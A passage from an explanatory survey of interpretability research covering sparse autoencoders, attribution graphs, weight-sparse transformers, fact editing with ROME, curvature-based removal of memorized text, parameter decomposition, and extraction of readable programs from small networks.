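In *SAEs Are Highly Dataset Dependent* (2024), Kissane and colleagues studied a direction that controlled whether a small chat model refused harmful requests. Autoencoders trained on general text could not describe this direction well with a few features, but those trained on chat conversations did better. An autoencoder may therefore miss a feature because of the text researchers trained it on, and the text needed to find that feature may differ from the model's own training data.

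The features an autoencoder finds also depend on the random seed, which sets its starting weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose trained autoencoders on the same activations and changed only the seed. In autoencoders with about 131,000 features for one layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features appeared under different seeds. Autoencoders with the penalty shown above were more stable than a popular newer design that keeps only the largest entries of f. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the features are a useful way to divide up the activations but not a complete list of what the model uses.

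Interpretable features do not prove that a model has learned anything. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025), Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders on transformers with random weights. By standard automatic measures, the features were about as interpretable as those from trained models. This is possible because a random network still gives each occurrence of a word the same starting vector, and a feature can respond to that vector. Some of the order that autoencoders find must therefore come from the text. To show that a trained model uses a feature, researchers need to change the feature and observe the effect.

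Features can still be more stable than circuits. *Artificial Unintelligence?* (2026) studied cyclic concepts such as months, weekdays and musical notes in a Qwen model. For seven kinds of concept, the circular arrangement of the activations also appeared on new prompts. All seven circuits worked on the prompts used to select them, but only three still scored above 0.80 on new prompts.

Knowing that an activation represents May doesn't explain how the model finds the month four months later. A circuit explains more of this step because it shows which parts of the model pass the information along for certain prompts. But neither a list of features nor a list of connections is a procedure that someone could run on every input.

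Building circuits from features does not remove the trade-off that Li and Subramani found. In Gemma 2 2B, circuits made of autoencoder features were about as specific to their tasks as circuits made of neurons, and only slightly more consistent across examples.

### Attribution graphs

Attribution graphs, which Ameisen and colleagues introduced in 2025, combine feature finding with circuit discovery. To build one for a prompt, researchers replace the model's feed-forward layers with transcoders whose features can contribute to every later layer. They keep the attention shares at the values the original model computed for that prompt, and add correction terms for the transcoders' errors. The features then affect one another in fixed proportions, so researchers can calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later feature and to the answer.

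Lindsey and colleagues used this method on a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas led to features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". As in the earlier experiment with Poland and China, the operation of finding a capital worked on new content. This time, the graph also showed an intermediate step, Texas, that the model had not written down.

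Each graph explains one prompt. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) point out in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* that the connections between features are noisy when described for all inputs at once, so clean circuits require a specific prompt. The graphs also do not fully explain why an attention head attends to one word and not another. This is a serious gap for an operation such as induction, because finding the earlier occurrence of a word is most of what an induction head does, and a graph that takes the attention shares as given leaves out that step.

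Franco and colleagues have since begun to fill this gap by tracing the signals that determine where each head attends, using a single run of the model and no replacement layers. They could describe many of these signals in a few words, but their circuits are also specific to particular prompts.

### Models trained to have small circuits

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI instead trained models to have small circuits from the start. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 remained. Each neuron could then connect to only a few others, which made the model less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

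They trained these transformers on Python code and tested them on 20 tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that reached a fixed level of performance. They replaced the activations outside it with their averages over the whole training distribution, so the averages could not contain clues from a narrow set of prompts. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Removing a circuit severely damaged performance on its task.

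The circuit for closing strings has nine connections. One neuron detects quotation marks, and another distinguishes single from double marks. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type. The main components have 41 connections in total, including the nine in the circuit, so this operation is nearly separate from the rest of the weights.

A second circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It could do this by counting open brackets, but it actually takes their average over all the preceding text. If b of the n tokens so far are open brackets, the signal is roughly

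b / n

and the model writes two closing brackets when the signal is large enough. Suppose the cutoff is 0.15. A nested list with two open brackets among ten tokens gives 0.2, so the model closes it correctly. With 40 tokens, the signal is only 0.05, and the model should close the list with one bracket instead of two.

Gao and colleagues tested this prediction on the full model, which failed on long nested lists as expected. They also made it write two brackets after a flat list by putting an unmatched open bracket in an earlier comment. Ordinary models of similar ability failed on long lists too. These results are some of the strongest evidence that a circuit can describe a model beyond the prompts researchers used to find it. They also help identify the algorithm the model learned, because a program that averages brackets would reproduce its mistakes, while a more useful program that counts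 them would not.

This circuit is less isolated than the one for strings. Its six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and some minor parts add another 1,217. Gao and colleagues think it would be difficult to find without examples of the task.

Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, both in training and in use. At a fixed size, making the weights sparser lowers performance. Larger models offer a better balance, but the researchers had trouble going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. They do not expect sparse models to match the most capable models.

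The researchers therefore tried to use sparse models to study ordinary ones. They trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense model, with extra layers that translated between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to write the other mark. A similar test with colons had a weaker effect. These preliminary results suggest that researchers could study a few important behaviors this way without building a sparse copy of everything a large model can do.

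Sparsity does not seem to stop the circuit found for a task from varying with the prompt, however. Wu, Tonin and Cevher examined OpenAI's sparse models and still found different circuits for different prompt templates. As the weights became sparser, circuits for the same task overlapped more, but so did circuits for different tasks. The extra overlap might mean that the model had merged two procedures into one, or only that it was using the same few parts for more purposes.

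The remaining weights may be easier to understand one by one. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models could be explained individually. This was not true of the weights in ordinary models, which researchers would first have to rewrite as simpler pieces.

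## Splitting the weights into separate mechanisms

Researchers have tested whether a fact is separate from the rest of a model's weights by editing that single fact and checking what else changes. They have also tried to split whole weight matrices into pieces with different functions.

### Rewriting one fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, first looked for where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, retrieves a fact. They used causal tracing, a form of activation patching. On a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", they added random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", which usually stopped the model from answering "Seattle". They then restored one activation to its value from a normal run and checked whether "Seattle" became likely again.

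Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single activation in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. At the same token, restoring feed-forward outputs recovered at most 6.6 points, compared with only 1.6 for attention outputs. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward layers in the middle of the model recall facts about a subject while the model processes the end of the subject's name.

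They then edited the weights with a method called ROME. It treats the second matrix W of one feed-forward layer as a store of keys and values. To move the Space Needle to Paris, the researchers take as the key k the average input that W receives at the end of "Space Needle" in various short contexts. They find the value v by gradient descent, looking for an output that makes the model answer "Paris" but barely changes how it continues "Space Needle is a". The new matrix is

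W + (v − W·k)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

where C, estimated from Wikipedia text, records how strongly the layer's usual inputs point in each direction. The formula stores the new pair exactly while disturbing common inputs as little as possible.

The earlier example of a layer that doubles its input shows what C does. Using the smallest weight change to store the exception that (0.6, 0.8) should give (0, 0) moved the output for (1, 0) from (2, 0) to (1.28, −0.96). If (1, 0) is nine times as common as (0, 1), ROME's formula gives (1.88, −0.16) for it, which is much closer to (2, 0). But the rarer input (0, 1) then gives (−1.41, 0.12) instead of (0, 2), a larger error than with the smallest weight change.

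Meng and colleagues tested ROME on 7,500 false statements and compared it with fine-tuning, which here means further training of one layer on the new statement:

| | New answer preferred, original wording | New answer preferred, other wordings | Old answer still preferred for similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

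In one test, an edit to the model changed the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine. The model then wrote that Curie had invented the first vaccine, but it described another physicist, Robert Millikan, as an astronomer both before and after the edit. The model therefore applied its general ability to write about someone's career to the new content.

However, an edit works in only one direction. Changing how the model completes "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in" does not change how it completes "The iconic landmark in Seattle is", so a full correction needs two edits. In a table of landmarks and cities, correcting one row would fix both.

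### Where a fact seems to be and where an edit works

The edits succeeded in the layers that causal tracing had identified, which suggested that the facts were stored there. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this by tracing 652 facts in GPT-J, a 28-layer model, and editing each one at several layers. In layer 6, where ROME normally edits this model, facts with a stronger tracing effect were slightly harder to edit (a correlation of −0.13).

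The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in how well edits worked, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. ROME scored above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tried except the last, although tracing placed many facts in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. They also tried erasing and strengthening existing facts, since knowing a fact's location might help more with those tasks. Across all methods and tasks, tracing explained at most an extra 3.2% of the variation.

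They suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that some happen to do so. Each layer adds its output to the same running vector, so an edit in one layer can override information from several others. They find this puzzling too, because rearranging a transformer's layers usually damages it badly.

ROME's success shows that a small change to the weights can override a fact, but it doesn't show where the original fact is stored. The edit may leave the original in the weights and add something that overrides it. That would matter to a company that has to delete private information, even if a user who only wants the right answer may not care.

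### Sorting weights by curvature

Merullo and colleagues tried to separate memorized text from everything else without looking for any particular passage. They split feed-forward matrices into pieces and deleted those with the lowest curvature.

Curvature measures how much the loss depends on a direction in the space of weights. If someone moves the weights of a trained network a short distance t along a direction, the loss rises by about

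½ · c · t²

where c is the curvature in that direction. Calculating every curvature exactly would require a grid with a row and a column for each weight, which is impossible for a model with billions of them. The researchers used an approximation called K-FAC.

Suppose a matrix receives the input a, and g is the slope of the loss as the matrix's output changes. As in the account of training, the slope for the whole matrix is then the outer product g aᵀ. The curvature along a piece u vᵀ is roughly the average of (u·g)²(v·a)² over many tokens. K-FAC treats the two factors as independent, which turns this into a product of two averages:

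curvature along u vᵀ ≈ average of (u·g)² × average of (v·a)²

For all directions at once, the approximation is

F ≈ G ⊗ A

where F is the grid of curvatures, G is the average of g gᵀ and A is the average of a aᵀ. The symbol ⊗ means that every entry of G multiplies every entry of A. Both G and A are small enough to compute. The researchers estimated them from about 20 million tokens of text, without marking any of it as memorized.

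Each of the two grids has a natural set of perpendicular directions, its eigenvectors. Call them u₁, u₂, … for G and v₁, v₂, … for A, with strengths λ₁, λ₂, … and μ₁, μ₂, …. The weight matrix is exactly the sum of the pieces

C_ij · u_i v_jᵀ, with C_ij = u_iᵀ W v_j

and the curvature for each piece is λ_i μ_j. The edit keeps the pieces with the highest curvature until they account for 60% of the total, then deletes the rest. Here, the text that the model processes determines which of the many possible splits to use.

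Deleting the flattest pieces can remove memorized text because curvature is averaged over many examples. Earlier research found that the loss on a single memorized example is unusually sharp, since a small change to the weights can stop the model from reproducing it, but most of this sharpness disappears in the average. Suppose 1,000 examples all use one shared direction with a curvature of 1, and one of them also depends on a private direction with a curvature of 50. Averaged over all the examples, the shared direction still has a curvature of 1, while the private one has a curvature of 0.05.

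### What the edit removed

Merullo and colleagues tested the edit on OLMo-2 7B, a language model whose training data is public, so they could find passages it had memorized. Given the first 64 tokens of a passage, the original model reproduced the next 48 exactly in 99.9% of cases. After they edited two feed-forward matrices in each of layers 23, 24 and 25, this fell to 3.4%. On famous historical quotations, which they had not used to develop the edit, exact recitation fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. A rival method that learns from examples of what to forget reduced exact recitation to 6.0% on the passages, but only to 60.0% on the quotations.

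The edit also made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text. Its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, rose from 19.0 to 22.8.

It is less clear how much of this success came from curvature. Singular value decomposition, a standard way to rank the pieces of a matrix from the weights alone, reduced recitation to 3.0% on the passages and 17.5% on the quotations, with a perplexity of 22.5. In a smaller model with 1 billion weights, curvature worked better on the quotations, reducing recitation to 27.7%, compared with 39.6% for singular value decomposition. The method also still needs some known memorized passages, which the researchers used to choose which layers to edit.

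An experiment with images gives more direct evidence that a network can learn a general rule as well as memorized items. Merullo and colleagues gave random labels to 10% of an image classifier's training pictures, so the classifier could learn those labels only by memorizing them. After the edit, the share of these pictures that received the memorized label fell from 81.6% to 3.5%, and the share that received the true label rose from 10.5% to 66.5%. Accuracy on new pictures also improved, from 67.0% to 71.7%. The network had evidently learned a general way to classify most of the mislabeled pictures, but the memorized labels had been overriding it. The edit worked much like subtracting the exception from the doubling grid, but nobody had to identify the exceptions first.

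Language models have many abilities between reciting text and applying a rule. The edit affected them to very different degrees:

| Task | Performance kept after the edit |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Open-book questions, with the source text in the prompt | 93–99% |
| Closed-book questions, answered from the weights | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Exact recitation | 3–16% |

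The contrast between open-book and closed-book questions comes close to separating operations from content. The edited model could still find and use a fact in its prompt, but it had lost some of the facts in its weights. Logical reasoning also survived, although scores above 100% do not necessarily mean that the model reasoned better. It wrongly evaluated "False or not True" as true while solving one logic problem that it got right only after the edit.

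### Why arithmetic went with the facts

The edited model retained its ability to do logic but got worse at arithmetic, even though arithmetic also follows rules. In one word problem, it wrote out the same steps as the original model but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Its score on the mathematics part of the MMLU-Pro exam fell from 23.4% to 15.8%, while its computer science score stayed at about 26%.

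Merullo and colleagues suggest that a model of this size may have memorized many arithmetic problems, or that it may have a procedure for arithmetic that needs precise weight directions few other tasks use. Earlier evidence that language models add using both wave-like representations of numbers and narrow heuristics does not settle which explanation is right.

The curvature ranking also cannot reliably distinguish a rarely used operation from a memorized item, because both can have the same average curvature. In the example with 1,000 inputs, if ten inputs use a direction for arithmetic, each with a curvature of 5, the average is again 0.05, the same as for the single memorized example. The method therefore separates directions that many inputs use from directions that few inputs use, which only partly matches the division between operations and content.

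Facts show the same pattern. The edit hardly affected accuracy on some common kinds of fact, such as a country's largest city, but it reduced accuracy on companies' chief executives by 78%. By this measure, a fact that comes up often enough resembles a general operation.

Merullo and colleagues also do not claim to have removed the memorized text completely. They expect that some of it could return after further training.

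### One fact in several formats

So far, we have treated a fact as a single item that is either in the weights or not. The program for capitals uses the row for Poland to answer every question about Poland's capital. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (Elhelo, Globerson and Geva, 2026) tested whether language models also store one copy of a fact for all purposes.

One study followed 230 facts through the training of OLMo-3-7B in six formats, including open questions, multiple choice and true-or-false statements. If every format drew on the same stored fact, a fact the model could recall in one format should also be available in any other format it had learned to handle. The fact was unavailable in 47.9% of the 1,031 testable cases. For a model with 32 billion weights, the figure was 50.3%.

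These numbers depend on how the researchers defined learning a format and knowing a fact. They counted a format as learned once the model reliably knew a quarter of the facts in that format, so some failures may reflect weak skill with the format rather than separate storage. They counted a fact as known if the model's confidence passed a threshold. The larger model's failure rate was 44.7% with a lower threshold and 33.5% with a higher one, while the smaller model's rate stayed near 50%.

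Elhelo and colleagues then searched for the parts of a model that support one fact in one format. They trained a mask to switch off a small set of neurons and attention heads. The mask had to damage the chosen fact in the chosen format without affecting the same fact in other formats or other facts in the same format. For the official languages of countries in OLMo-2-7B, switching off the selected parts reduced performance by 29–89% on the target and by at most 8% on everything else, measured with wordings not used in the search.

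They also ran the reverse test, replacing the country's name in a prompt with meaningless tokens and then copying in the selected parts' activations from a normal run. This restored 69–102% of the lost accuracy.

These results pass the ablation test for separate weights, since a researcher can remove an item of content without breaking the operation of answering such questions. However, the researchers removed something like "the official language of France, when asked as an open question", and the same fact remained in the other formats. Anyone who deletes a fact after testing it in one format may therefore leave it accessible in another.

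This doesn't show that the model has an entirely separate copy for each format. The search rewarded masks that affected only one format, so its success shows that some parts of the model are specific to a format, but the formats could still share other parts. The selected parts could also lie on a path between a shared fact and the answer in one format. Blocking that path would remove the answer, and copying its activations would restore it, even if the model stored the fact only once. Elhelo and colleagues found more overlap for formats in which the model chooses among answers than for those in which it has to produce one.

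By reasoning in writing before it answers, the model can apparently also reach a fact through the parts for a format other than the question's. When the researchers removed the parts for the question's own format, written reasoning largely recovered the lost answers. Removing the parts for other formats impaired written reasoning more than it impaired direct answers.

### Knowledge and reasoning by layer

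Knowledge and reasoning might still be separate on a larger scale, with facts in some layers and reasoning in others. In *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for this pattern in Qwen2.5-7B using questions from 24 benchmarks. They measured how widely each layer's attention was spread and how many of its activations were close to zero.

The benchmarks differed most clearly in the number of near-zero activations in the lower layers, but these differences did not separate knowledge from reasoning. They also depended heavily on how each question ended. When the researchers added "Answer:" to the end of every question, the new order of the benchmarks correlated with the old one at only 0.37.

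Another test did find a difference. The researchers trained a simple classifier to predict the right option from the model's activations before the model began to answer. At its best layer in Qwen, the classifier beat a simple baseline by 69 and 22 percentage points on two benchmarks of scientific and biomedical knowledge, but by only 18 and 11 points on benchmarks of logic and mathematics. Two other models showed a similar contrast.

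One explanation is that a model can often retrieve a fact as it reads the question but has to work out other answers step by step. The wrong options in the reasoning benchmarks also resembled the right ones more closely, which may have made the classifier's task harder. Wang and colleagues describe their findings as associations because they did not switch off or alter any layers. The study therefore gives no evidence that removing particular layers could remove a model's knowledge.

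### Pieces that only some inputs need

The curvature edit deletes the same pieces for every input. Parameter decomposition instead tries to split the weights so that each input needs only a few pieces, and different inputs can need different ones. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, developed an adversarial version of this method and applied it to a small language model. They write each weight matrix as

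W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

where each piece measures how far the input points along v and adds that amount of u to the output. The grid Δ contains whatever the pieces leave out. A matrix can have more pieces than rows or columns, so the method can in principle separate mechanisms that share dimensions through superposition.

A good decomposition has to meet four requirements:

1. The pieces, together with Δ, add up to the original weights.
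2. As few pieces as possible matter for any one input.
3. Removing any combination of the pieces that do not matter, wholly or partly, leaves the output nearly unchanged.
4. Each piece is as simple as possible.

The third requirement prevents the method from memorizing its inputs. For the grid that doubles everything, with inputs (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), a useless decomposition could give each input x its own piece, 2x·xᵀ. Each piece doubles its own input correctly when the others are off, but together they are only a lookup table. The flaw appears if the piece for (0.6, 0.8) is also on when the input is (1, 0), because the output becomes (2.72, 0.96) instead of (2, 0).

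A better decomposition has one piece that doubles the first number and another that doubles the second. For the input (1, 0), switching the second piece on or off does not change the output.

Nobody can test every combination. Bushnaq and colleagues train an extra network to estimate the importance of each piece for each token, from 0 to 1. They then multiply each piece by a number between its importance and 1, choosing some numbers at random and others by an adversarial search for the most damaging combination. Training adjusts the pieces and the importance estimates to limit this damage while keeping the number of important pieces low. A further penalty discourages pieces that are important too often, because such a piece may combine several unrelated mechanisms.

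### How well the pieces reproduce a model

The test model has four layers and 67 million weights. Its decomposition used about 10,000 pieces, and processing a token required 205 of them on average. By a stricter count, the method used about 6,500 to 7,000 pieces when the researchers varied the number available from half to four times the original. The number of features in transcoders, by contrast, grew almost in proportion to the number available. This suggests that the pieces depend less on the researchers' settings than transcoder features do.

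The decomposition copied the original model imperfectly. The original model's loss was 2.71, and the loss with every piece on and only Δ removed was 2.72. When the researchers kept only the pieces with an importance above zero, the loss rose to 2.94, which the original model had reached after about 12% of its training.

The adversarial tests also revealed weaknesses. When the adversary had 20 steps to search for a damaging combination of supposedly unimportant pieces, it changed the model's predictions moderately (a KL divergence of 0.83). With 160 steps, the KL divergence was 25.3, so some combinations could still destroy the model's behavior. Bushnaq and colleagues want to improve on this, but they don't think a decomposition should have to survive every possible attack. An adversary can combine many tiny interactions that would almost never matter in practice, and including them all would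 make the description much longer.

The same issue affects circuits made from the pieces. In one example, the model had to close an angle bracket after "< u , v". A circuit of 14 pieces predicted the bracket correctly with all the other pieces off, but failed completely when an adversary could turn the others on. When the researchers used the adversarial test to select a circuit for a similar prediction after "u", the circuit had 162 pieces.

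The decomposition reproduced the model more accurately than transcoders with the same number of active parts when both used their usual training objectives. This advantage disappeared when the researchers trained both on the same objectives, although the decomposition did better on objectives it had not been trained on. Its parts were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features, once the researchers ignored parts with very low importance.

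A piece can also correspond to an operation that spans several attention heads. In the second attention layer, removing one piece of the query matrix greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, an operation that several heads share.

But a single piece is usually too small to be a whole operation. It can pass on only one number, so even doubling a two-number input takes two pieces, and copying an arbitrary word would take many more. Each of those pieces might respond to a different kind of word, which would split a general operation up by content. Bushnaq and colleagues have a method for grouping pieces that tend to matter together, but they rarely used it because most single pieces were already interpretable.

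### An edit by hand

To see whether the pieces are useful for changing a model, Bushnaq and colleagues edited one by hand. Several pieces in the third layer matter mainly for the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)". The researchers kept the v of one of these pieces, so that it would still respond to the start of an emoticon, and replaced its u with a direction that raises the score of the letter "o". The model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces, such as ":o". Changing what follows every colon would not have worked, because most colons are not part of emoticons.

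This is a small version of the swap test, carried out in the weights. The operation that recognizes an emoticon stayed in place while its output changed.

With 947 examples, LoRA, a conventional training method that learns a small addition to an existing matrix, had fewer side effects than the hand edit, both near emoticons and in other text. With only ten examples, it had fewer side effects near emoticons but more elsewhere. Bushnaq and colleagues say they chose this task because the model seemed to have a few pieces devoted to it, so most edits would probably be harder.

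They also hope that decomposing the weights will make it easier to predict how a model behaves on a different distribution. A transcoder has a different form from the layer it imitates, so it can match that layer on familiar text but diverge from it on other inputs. The pieces of a decomposition and Δ add up to the original weights, so using all of them gives the same output as the model for any input.

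The importance network learned from ordinary text which pieces an input needs, and the loss figures come from held-out text of the same kind. The network may misjudge an unfamiliar input, because a piece that hardly matters for ordinary text could become important for a different kind of input. There is good reason to expect the method to be more reliable than a transcoder outside the training distribution, but these tests do not show that it is.

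### Pieces tied to features

Bushnaq and colleagues judge each piece largely by its effect on the model's final output, which becomes a less direct guide in models with many layers. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, propose a method that learns from the output of each matrix directly. It also pairs every piece of the weights with a feature in the activations. When the feature is present, the piece is on, and otherwise it is off. If x is the input to the matrix, its reconstructed output is

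ŷ = sum of (v·x)u over the pieces that are on

Training minimizes

‖y − ŷ‖² + λ‖r − r̂‖²

where y is the matrix's real output, r is the activation that contains the features, and r̂ is a copy of r made from them. The first term makes the pieces imitate the matrix, and the second makes the features describe the activations, as in a sparse autoencoder.

The researchers decomposed one matrix in each of three models, the largest being Qwen-3-8B, with about 32 pieces on at a time. To measure how interpretable the pieces were, they showed a language model four pieces of text that activated a given piece and one that activated a different piece. Its task was to find the odd one out, which it would do 20% of the time by guessing:

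| Model | Feature-based method | Transcoder | Adversarial method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 68% | 54% | 37% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 62% | 29% | 20% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 57% | 60% | 22% |

They also tested whether deleting pieces from the weights could change one chosen feature without changing others. In Qwen, deleting the most relevant pieces from the feature-based method was 6.7 times as selective as deleting the same number of random ones. For the adversarial method the ratio was 0.9, no better than random. Even the feature-based edits were far from selective, since the change in the chosen feature was only 0.053 times the change in the others.

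Cao and colleagues got the higher scores with weaker requirements, leaving out the training terms that make pieces add up to the original weights and remain valid under arbitrary combinations of ablations. They dropped these because the terms had mixed or negative effects in tests. Without them, the method has less protection against a decomposition that works like a lookup table, even if each piece is easy to recognize. The comparison also covers only one matrix per model, whereas Bushnaq and colleagues designed their method to decompose a whole network together.

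Cao and colleagues decomposed all 72 matrices of GPT-2 small into 442,368 pieces and re-examined the circuit that chooses between two names. One head in this circuit steers attention away from the repeated name. When they deleted one piece from its query matrix and one from its key matrix, this attention pattern became much weaker. They also traced the signals that reach the head to particular pieces in two earlier heads, one that detects repeated names and one that performs induction. This links the steps of the circuit to parts of the weights much smaller than whole heads.

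Some pieces were still less specific than the researchers wanted. One responded to the token after any name, rather than only the token after "John". But a piece that works for every name may be more useful to someone trying to extract the operation.

The links between pieces do not yet describe a procedure. Cao and colleagues score a link by how often two pieces are active together and how well the direction one writes matches the direction the other reads. Bushnaq and colleagues note that their graphs show how strongly one piece influences another but not the function that connects them, so nobody can compute an answer from a graph without running the original model.

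## Turning a trained network into a readable program

Some researchers have gone beyond studying circuits and pieces of the weights and tried to write what a network has learned as an ordinary program that can run without the network. If the network makes mistakes, the program can either reproduce them or follow the intended rule.

### Verified code and microscope AI

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose using neural networks to discover algorithms but not to run them. Networks learn well because training can improve their weights a little at a time, while a search through all possible Python programs has no gradient to guide it. Once training has found a good algorithm, they argue, ordinary software can run it just as efficiently.

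In their plan, people write a specification of what the software must do, with help from AI. AI systems then produce the code and a mathematical proof that it meets the specification. A small, trusted program checks the proof, and computers run only code that passes, so nobody needs to trust the network that discovered the algorithm or the AI that extracted it. Checking a proof is easy even when finding it is very hard, and one existing checker has only 300 lines of Python.

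The code could come from a model that writes down its own knowledge, much as a physicist writes down how objects fall, or from a second AI that examines the first one's weights. Tegmark and Omohundro worry that the first approach may not work until AI reaches human-level general intelligence, which could be too late for a method meant to keep such systems under control. Tegmark (2025) is more hopeful in *Provably Safe AI*. He reasons that cats cannot write code and people can write down a modest fraction of what they know, so perhaps the fraction a network can export also grows with its intelligence.

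This is a conjecture. The talk also reports that AI systems wrote verified code from a human specification in 82% of cases in the language Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. But those tests did not start from trained weights, so they provide little evidence about extraction.

A related idea is microscope AI, a term coined by Nick Cammarata. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (evhub, 2019) describes it as using machine learning to learn about the world without building systems that act in it. People would train a model, study what it had learned and use that knowledge themselves. Olah, an interpretability researcher, reports that studying image classifiers taught him many useful features for telling dog breeds apart. The post also describes a hypothetical "reverse compilation" of a network into code that people can understand, even if the code is as long as the Linux kernel.

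In the comments, Wei Dai asked whether such code would have to match the network exactly. Gabriel Goh, who worked with Olah at OpenAI, replied that the code should be able to replace the network without affecting final accuracy. Code could meet that standard and still make mistakes on different inputs than the network does. In a later review of the post, Daniel Filan pointed out that Go players had learned a lot from watching strong Go programs play but, as far as he knew, nothing from looking inside them.

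Verified code also needs a specification, which is easy to write for addition and much harder for most of what people want from AI. A discussion on the forum LessWrong, also titled *Provably Safe AI*, gives the example "no-one can fly this plane into a building". If an AI turns this sentence into a vast formal specification, people may find the result as hard to read as a network's weights. *Thoughts on Max Tegmark's AI verification* raises the related problem of how a specification can refer to the real world at all.

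Finally, some knowledge may be impossible to write as a short program. At the 2 bits per weight that Allen-Zhu and Li measured, a model with 7 billion weights can hold 14 billion bits, or 1.75 gigabytes. If those bits record arbitrary facts such as birth dates, no program that reproduces them all can be much smaller. The program might consist of a short procedure and a large table. The table would be easier to correct than weights, but someone would first have to recover every row from the network.

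### From a recurrent network to Python

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, automated the whole process for small recurrent networks. A recurrent network reads its input one item at a time and carries a list of numbers, the hidden state h, from each step to the next:

h ← f(h, x)

y = g(h)

Here x is the current input, y is the output, and f and g are small feed-forward networks. The method, MIPS, has four steps:

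1. Find a minimal network. MIPS trains five networks of each size it tries, moving to larger sizes until one of them answers every test question correctly. It then searches for a smaller size that also works.
2. Simplify the weights without changing the network's answers.
3. Translate the hidden states into bits or whole numbers.
4. Find formulas for f and g in terms of those bits or numbers, and print them as Python.

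The second step is possible because many sets of weights can produce the same behavior. For example, if f is linear apart from a constant, MIPS can multiply every hidden state by an invertible matrix and adjust the other weights to compensate. It looks for a version with many zeros and rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number. In one task, the network had to add up the last five numbers it read. The program extracted without simplification contained lines such as `next_b = b-c-d-e+x+480`. The simplified program stores the last five numbers in five variables, moves each along by one place at every step, and adds them up.

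The third step depends on the hidden states forming a regular pattern. If a hidden state is a single number that takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, all the gaps are multiples of 1.5. Subtracting 0.2 and dividing by 1.5 then gives the integers 1, 2, 4 and 5. In other networks, the hidden states form 2, 4 or 8 clusters, which can be encoded as one, two or three bits.

Binary addition is an example of the second kind. The network reads one digit from each number at a time, and its hidden states form four tight clusters. Nothing labels these clusters, and there are 24 ways to match them with the pairs 00, 01, 10 and 11. MIPS tries all 24 and keeps the one that leads to the shortest program. If a and b are the two bits, and c and d are the digits just read, the core of the program is

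```
next_a = b ^ c ^ d
next_b = b+c+d > 1
```

The symbol ^ gives 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. So a is the output digit and b is the carry, as in addition by hand. For 3 + 6, which is 011 + 110 in binary, the program works from right to left:

| Place | Digit of 3 | Digit of 6 | Carry in | Output | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ones | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Twos | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
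| Fours | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Eights | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The output is 1001, or 9. These two lines contain no training examples. Michaud and colleagues also used Dafny to prove that the program adds any two binary numbers correctly, and they did this part by hand. The proof covers the program but not the network. The program's bits are always exactly 0 or 1, but the network's hidden states are only close to the centers of their clusters, and small deviations might add up over a long input.

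MIPS produced a program with perfect accuracy for 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, a language model from 2023, did so for 30 when given examples of the inputs and outputs, but it failed on 13 of the tasks that MIPS solved. Michaud and colleagues had excluded every task that their networks did not learn perfectly, so the networks made no mistakes on the test data and the extracted programs followed the intended rule.

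MIPS worked only in a narrow range of cases. It extracted addition in base 2 but not in bases 3 to 7, and running totals modulo 3 but not modulo 4 to 8. In some networks, noise produced a few wrong entries in the table of hidden states. A person could still see the rule, but MIPS failed because it needs a formula that fits every entry. A two-part code would have allowed a rule with a few exceptions. MIPS also failed on tasks such as finding the most common digit so far, where the networks used continuous quantities that do not form clusters.

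### A transformer designed for extraction

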